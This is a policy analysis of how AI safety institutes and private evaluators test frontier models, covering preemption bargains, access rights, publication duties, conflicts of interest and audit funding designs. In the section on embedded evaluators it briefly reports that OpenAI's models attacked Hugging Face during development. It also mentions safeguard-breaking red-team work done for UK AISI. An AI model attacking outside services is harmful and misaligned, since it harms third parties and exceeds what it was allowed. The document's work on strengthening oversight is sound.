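Under OpenAI's proposals, developers that agreed to testing by CAISI would have received relief from state AI laws, the kind of benefit that Stigler thought industries seek from the state. This relief would have made an agreement with CAISI valuable to a developer whatever the tests found.

A court would have to honor a legal exemption even if the testing behind it was lenient, whereas customers can ignore a lenient government test. A company offered an exemption would therefore have less reason to want rigorous tests and more reason to press for cheap, private ones.

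CAISI could have its own reason to ask little of developers if ministers or legislators judged it by how many companies had signed up. OpenAI's letter also proposed letting developers choose between CAISI and the European code, so CAISI might have lost companies to the code if its own requirements were stricter.

The bargain could also strengthen an institute. Suppose a developer values the testers' help at 4 and relief from state duties at 6. It would accept a burden of up to 4 in staff time, delay and embarrassment for the help alone, and up to 10 if testing also brought relief. CAISI could use the difference to demand earlier access or the right to publish.

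Exchanging relief from state AI laws for federal testing works only if CAISI can end the relief when a developer refuses to cooperate. If the exemption lasts as long as the agreement is formally in force, a developer could deliver its model two days before launch and still keep the exemption. But the power to end the relief would also put new pressure on CAISI. A harsh finding could expose a company to millions of dollars in state penalties, so its lobbyists would have much more reason to contest the finding with CAISI or officials above it.

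Those officials could also use the agreements to punish or reward companies. An administration could leave a company it disliked subject to state law by declining to sign an agreement with it, or protect a company it favored from the consequences of a bad test. The government's hostility to Anthropic in 2026 makes this danger plausible.

The two House proposals avoid most of these problems because they impose federal duties on every developer above a certain size and do not make relief from state law depend on signing an agreement. Under the FRONTIER Act, an agreement with CAISI would bring no legal benefit, so the bill gives developers no new reason to weaken CAISI's tests. Developers would instead have reason to put pressure on the private auditors and the official who licenses them.

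### Whether one national standard is worth the price

Supporters argue that developers should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who backed the June draft, warned in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would leave America behind China. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that both governments and companies face uncertainty when no clear statute covers advanced models.

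State laws on catastrophic risk so far differ little. Bullock describes the transparency rules in the three laws as substantially identical. A developer can meet the different reporting deadlines by reporting to every state within 72 hours, or sooner in an emergency. The argument about a patchwork is stronger as a prediction, because states may well pass stricter and less similar laws in the next few years.

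Opponents of preemption most want to protect future state laws. Bullock expects that, without preemption, states would pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically impossible in 2026, as the risks become harder to deny. Preemption would block those laws and leave Congress as the only source of stronger rules, though Congress has found AI laws much harder to pass than the states have.

State officials have objected more to preemption than to federal testing. In May 2025, forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the moratorium, arguing that it would remove state protections without replacing them. A bipartisan group of 36 wrote again that November, when Republicans were trying to add preemption to a defense bill. The 2026 proposals address part of this complaint by creating federal duties and letting attorneys general who opt in enforce them, but they would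 not satisfy officials who want to write stricter rules of their own.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is also easier to weaken than to strengthen. It lets the under secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law. Suppose better methods let a company build a dangerous model with less computing power. The under secretary could not extend the law to that company, and states could not require it to publish a framework or submit to an audit, so any fix would have to come from Congress.

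### Federal expertise and the order of events

Unlike the states, the federal government has the classified knowledge needed to test for weapons risks and long experience writing technical rules. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted" standards, but the field has few, and the state gives no agency explicit power to write better ones. Bullock argues that if AI becomes a grave threat to national security, only the federal government could regulate it competently, and that it should start building the necessary skills now because doing so would take years.

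That is a good argument for funding CAISI but not for overriding state law, since Congress can fund CAISI on its own. Representative Scott Franklin, another backer of the June draft, was already seeking more money for CAISI through the ordinary budget process. Bullock supports the federal half of the draft but concluded that its preemption was so broad that the draft as a whole would do more harm than good.

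Federal expertise is also useful only if the department in charge wants to use it. Bullock doubts that Lutnick's Commerce Department would prioritize auditing, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. An indifferent administration might leave a federal law mostly unenforced, after that law had replaced a state law that would have continued to bind developers.

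The order in which the two parts of the exchange take effect also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that Congress can abolish state law with one sentence, while evaluation methods and qualified assessors will take years to develop. The FRONTIER Act gives the government 180 days to write its main rules and developers a year to publish their frameworks. If preemption began on the day the president signed the bill, California's duty to publish a framework could lapse up to a year before the federal one started. A clause keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect would prevent this gap and place little burden on developers, who already comply with SB 53.

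### Whether the bargain leads to compulsory testing

The best practical argument for the bargain is that Congress may not regulate AI developers without it. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and found one only by agreeing to duties that the moratorium had lacked. The terms improved quickly for people who want oversight. In 2025 OpenAI offered voluntary testing in return for relief from state law, and the moratorium's supporters offered nothing. A year later the sponsors of preemption offered compulsory audits and the power to suspend a model.

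The terms can also get worse, as they did in Anthropic's draft. The draft appeared after a summer in which AI agents caused several serious incidents, and Hashim argues that this was a time to ask for more than the FRONTIER Act, not less. Anthropic's draft would not have let federal safety rules evolve. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objected that a law that displaces state safety rules should at least allow that.

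So far, none of these proposals clearly gives CAISI what the institutes most need, which is the right to test a model that its developer would rather withhold. The June draft kept government testing voluntary, and the later proposals rely on private evaluators. If they passed, developers would be accountable to someone, but CAISI would probably still need developers to agree before it could test their models.

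Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which should make broad preemption harder to achieve. Many Democrats disliked even the June draft, and the House Democrats' commission on AI complained that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". A new majority could try to pass compulsory testing without preempting state law, but the bill would need the signature of a president who has tried to remove state AI laws since 2025. Any federal law before 2029 may therefore still have to include some relief for developers.

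## Rules proposed to protect an institute's access, findings and staff

Legislators and researchers have proposed giving the institutes a legal right of access, which the federal bills do not include. They have also suggested rules on what an institute publishes, whom it employs, and who funds and directs it. Most of these safeguards would require the institute to give up something it now has.

### A legal right of access

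If the law required developers to hand over their models, they could not punish a harsh report by withholding their next model. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". A right of access would not solve that problem, because it would not give an institute the power to stop a model's release.

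If a law gave an institute only a right of access, a company could still deliver its model late or with safeguards on. A useful law would therefore set a minimum testing period, require a version with reduced safeguards, and entitle the institute to the company's own test results. UK AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a four-week testing period would mean the institute had one of OpenAI's models under review roughly 40% of the time. Testing could run alongside the company's final checks to shorten the delay, but developers would probably still object. The institute would also need enough staff to use the time.

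In a 2024 statement carried by Wired-Gov, the Commons science committee called on the next government to name publicly any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release. This would have been useful then, because the public did not know which companies had reportedly failed to keep the Bletchley commitment. But it would expose only developers that refused outright. To expose rushed tests as well, the institute would have to publish the date it received each model and the version it got.

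Testers also learn little about how a company built a model from access to the finished version. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies report AI's role in their own research. This would reduce information capture on one important subject, though officials would still need a way to check the reports.

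In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, published principles for AI legislation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The principles are not binding, and CAISI still depends on agreements.

### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers that both institutes lack. Under the European Union's AI Act, it can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. It can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through the company's interface or at a deeper level, including to source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

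The Commission could enforce these powers only from 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the Office has used them to make a developer provide documents or give it access to a model, and a request for documents can stay confidential. The Act lets the Office hold talks with a company before demanding access, so the powers could have some effect without a formal demand.

The European power is designed as a backup. The Office can evaluate a model when a company's documents leave doubt about whether it has complied with the law, or when the Office is investigating a serious risk across the Union. UK AISI often gets models before launch. If Britain copied the European rule and developers then stopped volunteering their models, UK AISI might run fewer tests before launch despite its new legal right.

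### Britain's unfinished plan for a statutory institute

The government elected in July 2024 agreed that Britain needed a law on AI. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, it promised to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models and to put the institute on a statutory footing. The government said this would strengthen the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers, which suggests that the plan may never have included a right to demand models.

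The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports of a stronger bill that would have made companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. This would presumably have made the Bletchley promise of early access enforceable. The bill would also have turned the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

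Ministers later spoke less about legislation. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark was asked, in a parliamentary question headed "AI Security Institute", whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. Clark answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In April, Narayan (2026) gave a similar answer in *Artificial Intelligence* to a question about compulsory safety assessments, and said the institute's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions.

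In September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that no single body coordinated AI regulation. The committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth", in the words of *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). If such a body took the legal powers, UK AISI could remain a research institute that depends on goodwill. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

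On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that he warned Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) noted that he spoke after a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. UK AISI therefore still has no basis in law, more than two years after the government took office.

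Reynolds has a point about access, because most developers of the leading models are outside Britain's legal reach, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself observed. A British law could apply when a company sells a model in Britain, but the company could respond by delaying its launch there. Voluntary access is not secure either, because the White House interrupted UK AISI's access in September 2026 without any British law to provoke it.

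His argument also covers only part of what a statute could do. Parliament could require the institute to publish its findings, protect its director from dismissal and guarantee its budget, all without making a developer hand over anything. The risk of losing models is a much weaker reason to reject those measures.

### A duty to publish and open agreements

A publication rule could let developers comment on a draft report but not veto it. For example, the institute might send the company the draft and give it 14 days to reply. The company could correct errors and request redactions, but only on grounds listed in the law, such as trade secrets, classified information or details that would help an attacker. The institute would decide whether to make the changes, and would state in the published version how many passages it had removed and on which grounds.

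This would take staff time, and some companies would probably go to court over what counts as a trade secret. It need not delay reports, because the 14 days could start before the model's launch. UK AISI already has part of the necessary procedure, since it drafts its reports and expected headline statements before testing begins. Neither institute has announced a guaranteed right to publish.

A legal duty to publish findings would protect an institute better than a right to publish them. When the law requires publication, a developer or minister gains less by pressing the institute to stay silent, and its staff can truthfully say that they had no choice. Senator Ted Budd's request that CAISI publish "to the extent possible" would leave the decision with the officials who had reportedly told it to stop. An institute with a duty to publish could still avoid an awkward report by not running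 the test, so the law would need to cover the list of planned tests as well as the results.

Publishing the agreements between institutes and developers would expose any veto the companies already have. The case for releasing the White House's testing framework applies equally to CAISI's agreements and to UK AISI's research agreement with Google DeepMind. A company would find it harder to ask for control over a report if the public could read the request. But the parties could move sensitive terms into a separate contract, so a disclosure rule would have to cover every document that affects testing or publication.

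### Separating testers from advisers and promoters

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and split its work between two agencies. Some American legislators see a milder version of the same conflict at CAISI, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to encourage economic growth. Transformer reported that the AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or into a separate agency within the department. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State.

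Moving CAISI out of NIST could replace one conflict of interest with another. The Department of Energy has national-security expertise and powerful computers, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Department of War buys AI. A move would also weaken CAISI's connection with NIST's measurement scientists, and because the office is so small, it could disrupt its work for months.

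An institute could have one team help developers repair safeguards and another judge the result. The second team would choose its own attacks and would not join the weekly calls with the company's engineers. This would reduce the temptation to approve one's own advice, but the evaluators would lose inside knowledge that helps them find flaws. UK AISI could probably form two teams, but CAISI is much smaller and would struggle to do so in every specialty.

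The Federation of American Scientists proposed a related division of duties in October for the classified hacking tests, which the NSA's director both sets and applies. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers as outside assessors, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centers do not depend on developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work. An extra assessor adds time and expense, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centers it names already have secure facilities, technical staff and defense contracts.

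Britain has moved closer to combining these roles. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The address on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has responsibilities in both the Cabinet Office, which houses the institute, and the business department. These links may give the institute's warnings more influence, but they also give people with other goals more opportunities to affect its work.

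Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise UK AISI not to become a research funder or lead the public sector's adoption of AI, mainly because these roles would overstretch its staff. Following this advice would also reduce its conflicts of interest. However, they want the institute to help British testing companies grow, which would give it another industry to promote.

### Registers, share sales and waiting periods

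Wei and colleagues recommended stronger ethics and transparency requirements to limit industry influence on AI policy. Existing rules cover some financial interests, but an institute could extend the terms that Ian Hogarth accepted as chair to all senior technical staff. These staff would publicly declare their interests when they started work and sell any shares in companies whose models the institute tests. They would also stay out of tests of a recent employer's models, and wait before taking a job with a developer whose models they had tested.

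These rules would address financial ties and, to some extent, the hope of a better job, but not a shared outlook. They would also keep staff away from the models they know best.

Waiting periods would be expensive for both the government and the testers. If ten testers left for developers each year and the government paid each $200,000 to wait 12 months, it would spend $2 million, a fifth of CAISI's annual appropriation but about 2% of UK AISI's budget. A tester with a $1 million offer would still give up $800,000, and some specialists would refuse to join an institute on those terms. A shorter wait, limited to companies whose models the person had tested in the past year, would deter fewer applicants.

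### Public money, better pay and government computers

The AI Security and Innovation Act would also give CAISI a basis in law and more money. The House science committee approved it on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reported that its supporters had wanted closer to the $100 million in the Great American AI Act draft, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million. The $20 million is less than a quarter of UK AISI's budget, and the bill only authorizes it, so Congress would still have to provide the money. The bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September.

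Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a Republican, addressed the same problem in a letter to the White House on 13 October. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked for CAISI to have the budget and expertise to keep pace with frontier models. They also wanted CAISI, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently for serious national-security risks, and qualified outside testers to add to that work. Johnson's (2026) press summary, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, describes the letter as urging compulsory standards and tests. In the passages on CAISI and testing capacity, the senators ask for resources but do not propose a legal right to obtain a model.

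The Federation of American Scientists has a more ambitious plan, a National AI Laboratory sponsored by the Commerce Department. It would be a federally funded research and development center, like NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs. Such centers work for the government under long-term contracts but can hire outside civil-service rules. The new laboratory would pay more competitively than CAISI and have its own computing budget. It would also let researchers publish, which might attract people who dislike the secrecy of industry.

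A prototype with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, or roughly $186,000 per person, including computers and offices. Given what AI companies pay, a laboratory of that size and budget would be allowed to offer competitive salaries, but it would need a larger budget or a smaller staff to pay them to most of its employees.

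Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up, and Commerce does not appear to have started. The laboratory would also have a conflict of interest, because it would test American companies' models while supporting exports and helping those companies remain trusted suppliers abroad. It would still face political pressure, because it would depend on its sponsor for contracts. The Federation reports that the Department of Energy's closer oversight of its own centers raised concerns about micromanagement.

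Government-owned computers would let an institute test open-weight models without a company's help and free it from relying on donated cloud credits. They would help with a closed model only if its developer agreed, or was legally required, to install it on them. The government would then have to protect the model's weights from foreign spies. The Federation also mentions a separate proposal for a NIST foundation that could take private donations. This would bring in money faster but could recreate the dependence on industry that public funding is supposed to remove.

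### A fixed-term director and an outside scientific board

The institutes' leaders are easy to replace. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but no statute protects that independence. The center had three leaders between April and July 2026. Transformer argues that putting CAISI into law would help protect it from political influence. The law could also give the director a fixed term, such as five years, and allow dismissal only for misconduct or inability to do the job.

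Britain already protects its official economic forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, in a similar way. The chancellor needs a Commons committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the chair, who serves a fixed term. The forecaster also has a legal right to the government information it needs. Fixed terms are a weaker protection in the US. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics partway through a four-year term, after a disappointing jobs report.

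An outside scientific board could check whether the institute's published conclusions match its test results and ask why it had dropped a line of research. This would make it easier to detect political interference and an agenda shaped by industry. The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of experts independent of AI developers, who can alert the AI Office to serious risks. Britain and the US would have trouble filling such a board without people who own shares in AI companies, receive grants from them or recently worked in the industry. A board could include a few of these people if it published their interests and kept them out of decisions about companies they have ties to.

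More independence would also make it harder to hold an institute to account. In September 2026 the Commons committee then called the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to UK AISI's director that the institute had left its request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when members would be away. A director whom ministers cannot easily dismiss should have to respond to Parliament within a set time.

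### Conflicts between the safeguards

Legal powers could end much of the informal cooperation on which good testing depends, and a law that makes a company hand over a model can hardly make its engineers helpful. Suppose an institute values access to the model at 6, informal help at 4 and publishing a criticism at 3. If there is a 40% chance that the developer will retaliate by withdrawing everything, the expected loss is 4 and the institute stays silent. If the law secures the model, the developer can withdraw only the informal help, so the expected loss falls to 1.6 and the institute publishes.

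The developer might instead resent the law so much that it stops helping, regardless of what the institute publishes. The institute would then have no voluntary help to lose by publishing its findings, but its tests would be worse. One solution is to use the legal power only for a basic evaluation and keep joint red-teaming voluntary, with a different team doing each. A company that refused to help improve its safeguards would still have to provide the model.

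If access remains voluntary, a duty to publish could reduce it, because a developer can avoid bad publicity by staying away. After UK AISI published a critical report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI still gave the institute its next model. This suggests that some developers would accept such a duty. But the institute had chosen to publish that report, and a company might react differently to a law that guaranteed many more like it.

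Strict staff rules make sense only once pay is high enough to attract replacements. At CAISI's present budget, a broad ban on recent developer employees could remove bias, but the institute would lose much of its expertise. Public registers and recusal from tests of a former employer's models would cost less, and the institute could introduce them first.

An institute that stopped taking company money and gained legal powers would depend less on industry but more on politicians. Ministers would control its whole budget and have more reason to control its decisions, because they could use an order to hand over a model to harass a company they dislike. A right of access should therefore come with protection for the director, a duty to publish and a duty to give written reasons for each demand.

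| Safeguard | Route of influence it would close | What it would leave open | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | Developers withholding models after criticism | Unhelpful engineers; political misuse | The European AI Office has one; UK AISI and CAISI do not |
| Naming developers that refuse tests | Refusals that the public never hears about | Late delivery or limited access | Proposed in Britain in 2024 |
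| Duty to publish, with limited redactions | Findings softened or suppressed for companies or ministers | Avoiding awkward tests | Neither institute has announced one |
| Published agreements | Hidden vetoes over reports | Terms in separate contracts | Partly adopted in Britain |
| Separate testing and advisory teams | Leniency toward safeguards the institute helped repair | Pressure from a shared director or minister | Neither institute has announced one |
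| Move away from departments that promote industry | Pressure to favor economic growth over candid findings | New conflicts in the new department | A House bill would order a study for CAISI |
| Registers, share sales and waiting periods | Financial ties and hopes of a job | A shared outlook | Partly in force |
| Public funding, higher pay and government computers | Reliance on company grants and credits; loss of staff | Dependence on ministers; closed models | Partly adopted in Britain; proposed in the US |
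| Fixed-term director and scientific board | Political control; an agenda narrowed by industry | Unlawful dismissal; conflicted board members | Neither institute has a fixed-term director set by statute |

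## Adding private evaluators and auditors

An institute's timidity would matter less if other outsiders tested the same models. If UK AISI softened a finding, another evaluator might report it plainly, and a developer that shut the institute out would still face scrutiny from others. But private evaluators need the same access from developers as the institutes do, hire from the same small pool of specialists, and often take developers' money. Having several outside evaluators also makes it easier for a developer to do without an institute.

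Extra testers help less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose a tester misses a certain flaw 30% of the time. If two such testers err independently, the chance that both miss it is 9%. If they always miss it together, for instance because the developer gave both an early version of the model, the chance is still 30%.

### Licensed verifiers

Most of the American proposals rely on IVOs like those in the FRONTIER Act. The government sets safety outcomes and licenses these private bodies, which compete to certify that developers meet those outcomes. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* credits the idea to Gillian Hadfield and to Dean Ball, now at OpenAI. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than any agency and can update their standards faster than legislators can.

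Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favors mandatory verification for catastrophic risks and a voluntary system for harm to people and property. The table below draws on *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a November 2026 paper by Uma Kalkar and three colleagues. Of the three state laws listed, only Illinois's requires developers to hire a private evaluator or auditor.

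| Law or bill | Status | Duty on developers | Who approves the evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | None; a pilot with up to five IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Annual audit from 2028, for large developers | No agency named |
| California SB 813 | Reportedly law since September 2026 | None | Government Operations Agency |
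| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Assessment every six months, for the largest developers | Commerce Department |

Accounts of SB 813 conflict. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed, and says it would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. Kalkar and colleagues, writing later, list SB 813 as enacted and describe only a system for recognizing qualified IVOs. California may have passed a version without the protection from lawsuits.

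Illinois requires auditors to be "financially independent" of frontier companies. If the developer pays for its own audit, this requirement can amount to little more than a ban on the auditor owning shares in the company.

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed setting up an industry body to test models before release. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Such a body could set common standards without waiting for Congress, but it would judge the companies that created it.

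### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, without waiting for a federal law, Dario Amodei and then Sam Altman pledged to let private evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI with access much like an employee's. Apollo Research, an evaluator that hopes to do this work, makes the case for it in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. But a model can do damage inside the company long before then, and testing the model reveals little about how well the company monitors it. Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, and argues that final tests could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

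Embedded evaluators could learn things the institutes usually cannot, such as how a company trains its models and uses them internally. The United States similarly stations inspectors at nuclear plants, but those inspectors work for the government.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, asked developers in an open letter to choose evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026) replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's members have close ties to one another and to the industry. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. The chief executive of Guidelight, a third evaluator, used to advise OpenAI. Many of these groups also grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI's extreme risks. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble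 for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for that connection.

These ties could produce the shared outlook that Kwak calls cultural capture. Twelve organizations with similar staff, funders and ideas may overlook the same things, so they could add less protection than twelve more varied organizations would. The ties don't show that any evaluator has been lenient with a developer, and people who worry about extreme risks may judge developers harshly.

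### The dispute over publication

Both companies had promised evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei said they should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both had sought significant control over publication, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals.

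*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic responded that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

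OpenAI's position is better than the terms in its 2025 contracts, which required its written approval. If evaluators can disclose large cuts, readers at least know that something is missing. Anthropic's exception is more worrying, because a new evaluator has the most to gain from a good relationship and the least reputation to protect. Anthropic is paying Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, to be its first embedded evaluator, and the exception would cover Faculty if Anthropic counts it as new. Faculty also helped UK AISI break language models' safeguards in 2023, which illustrates how few experienced testers there are.

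The negotiators also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets. But if the rule applied to whole organizations and not just individuals, a small evaluator could have only one client and would lose all its business if that client left.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators and the planned investigations, but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

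### The White House deadline

OpenAI presented these agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December, the companies agreed with the president's AI task force that each would hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models.

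The accord is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Faisal reported in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) that a company faces no penalty for missing the deadline. The deadline still has some value because anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor.

Under the schedule, each company will choose its auditor, and may agree on the scope of the work, before it settles the standards for its own controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews. A cautious company could use the extra month to get expert advice on those standards, but a less cautious one could hire whichever firm would demand the least of it.

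### Grading how much an audit can prove

When a company announces that it has passed an outside audit, customers cannot tell whether the auditor read a few documents or spent months inspecting its systems. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show the difference. At higher levels, the auditor depends less on the company's own claims.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
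|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Starting point for all frontier developers |
| 2 | Risks across the whole company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | More than level 2, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

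Level 1 matched the best practice in the field when the paper appeared. So even a good audit today cannot rule out that a developer has misled the auditor, and the same is presumably true of the institutes' tests. The paper also calls for audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a company makes a major change to its model.

To protect auditors' independence, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that they disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for a favorable auditor. It would also require people who move between developers and auditors to wait before starting the new job. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from taking part in any assessment of a company in which they or their close family own shares, and bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

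These rules would still let an auditor depend on a developer for its fees. The January paper calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but its summary of recommendations does not choose one. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy chief who founded AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI's funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, and that current and former employees of frontier developers have donated to it. The paper's co-authors include staff of Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, METR and Apollo Research. Many of the people who know most about AI auditing would therefore benefit if the market for it grew.

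### Separating who pays from who evaluates

Kalkar and colleagues focus their design on the problem of fees. They compare AI evaluators with the credit-rating agencies that banks paid to rate securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and the ratings stopped reflecting the risk.

Under their plan, a law would make developers pay evaluation fees in advance into a common fund, much as American drug companies pay fees toward the government's review of their medicines. Each developer's fee would depend on how much work its models were likely to require, given factors such as how many model families it had and how much they changed. A publicly accountable body would approve the fees and the fund's budget, and independent auditors would check the accounts every year.

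A fund administrator, governed separately from the officials who license IVOs, would divide the money into five accounts. The largest would pay for evaluations. Another, a protected reserve, would pay for retests and incident investigations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that spending. The other three would cover shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration.

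IVOs would then bid for each evaluation by submitting a plan stating what they would test, how they would test it, and what evidence they would need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would discard technically inadequate bids before comparing prices. It could rotate the work among qualified bidders so that the same firms did not always win. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose a replacement. The fund would pay the evaluator as it completed agreed stages of the work, regardless of its findings, which the administrator would not see.

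Suppose an evaluator earns $6 million a year, half of it from one developer. If the developer pays directly, a harsh report could cost the evaluator $3 million a year. With a common fund, the developer owes the same fee whether the report is harsh or mild, and the committee decides who gets the next evaluation. The evaluator then has less reason to please the developer and more reason to please the committee. Developers could still lobby together for lower fees, which would leave every evaluator with less time for each model.

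The fund would not itself give evaluators access to information, so the plan also includes an arbitration authority to settle disputes about what a developer must hand over. An evaluator could also report that it lacked enough evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could no longer pass by withholding records that might make it fail.

Only the developer and the licensing body would automatically receive the full report. Insurers and companies that use the model would get the findings relevant to them, and bodies settling a dispute would get the parts relevant to it. The public would get only a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits, along with anonymous findings pooled across evaluations. This would improve on UK AISI's pooled report, which did not connect results to models, but would give readers far less than the institute's report on GPT-6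 Astra.

Most of the bodies in this plan do not exist, and only a legislature could make developers pay. Anthropic has proposed a partly similar plan. Its policy framework, according to The Decoder, calls for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them so that companies cannot pick the most lenient. But the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October would let a developer pay its own evaluator.

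### Whether a paid verifier is worse than a public institute

AI Frontiers objects that under the FRONTIER Act and similar schemes, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Such a verifier has more to lose than a public institute. In the earlier illustration, an institute with a 20% chance of losing access worth 10 expects to lose 2, so it publishes a criticism worth 3. A private verifier that also stands to lose fees worth 10 expects to lose 4, so it stays silent. A developer can also decline to renew a contract without explaining why, which attracts less attention than shutting out a government laboratory.

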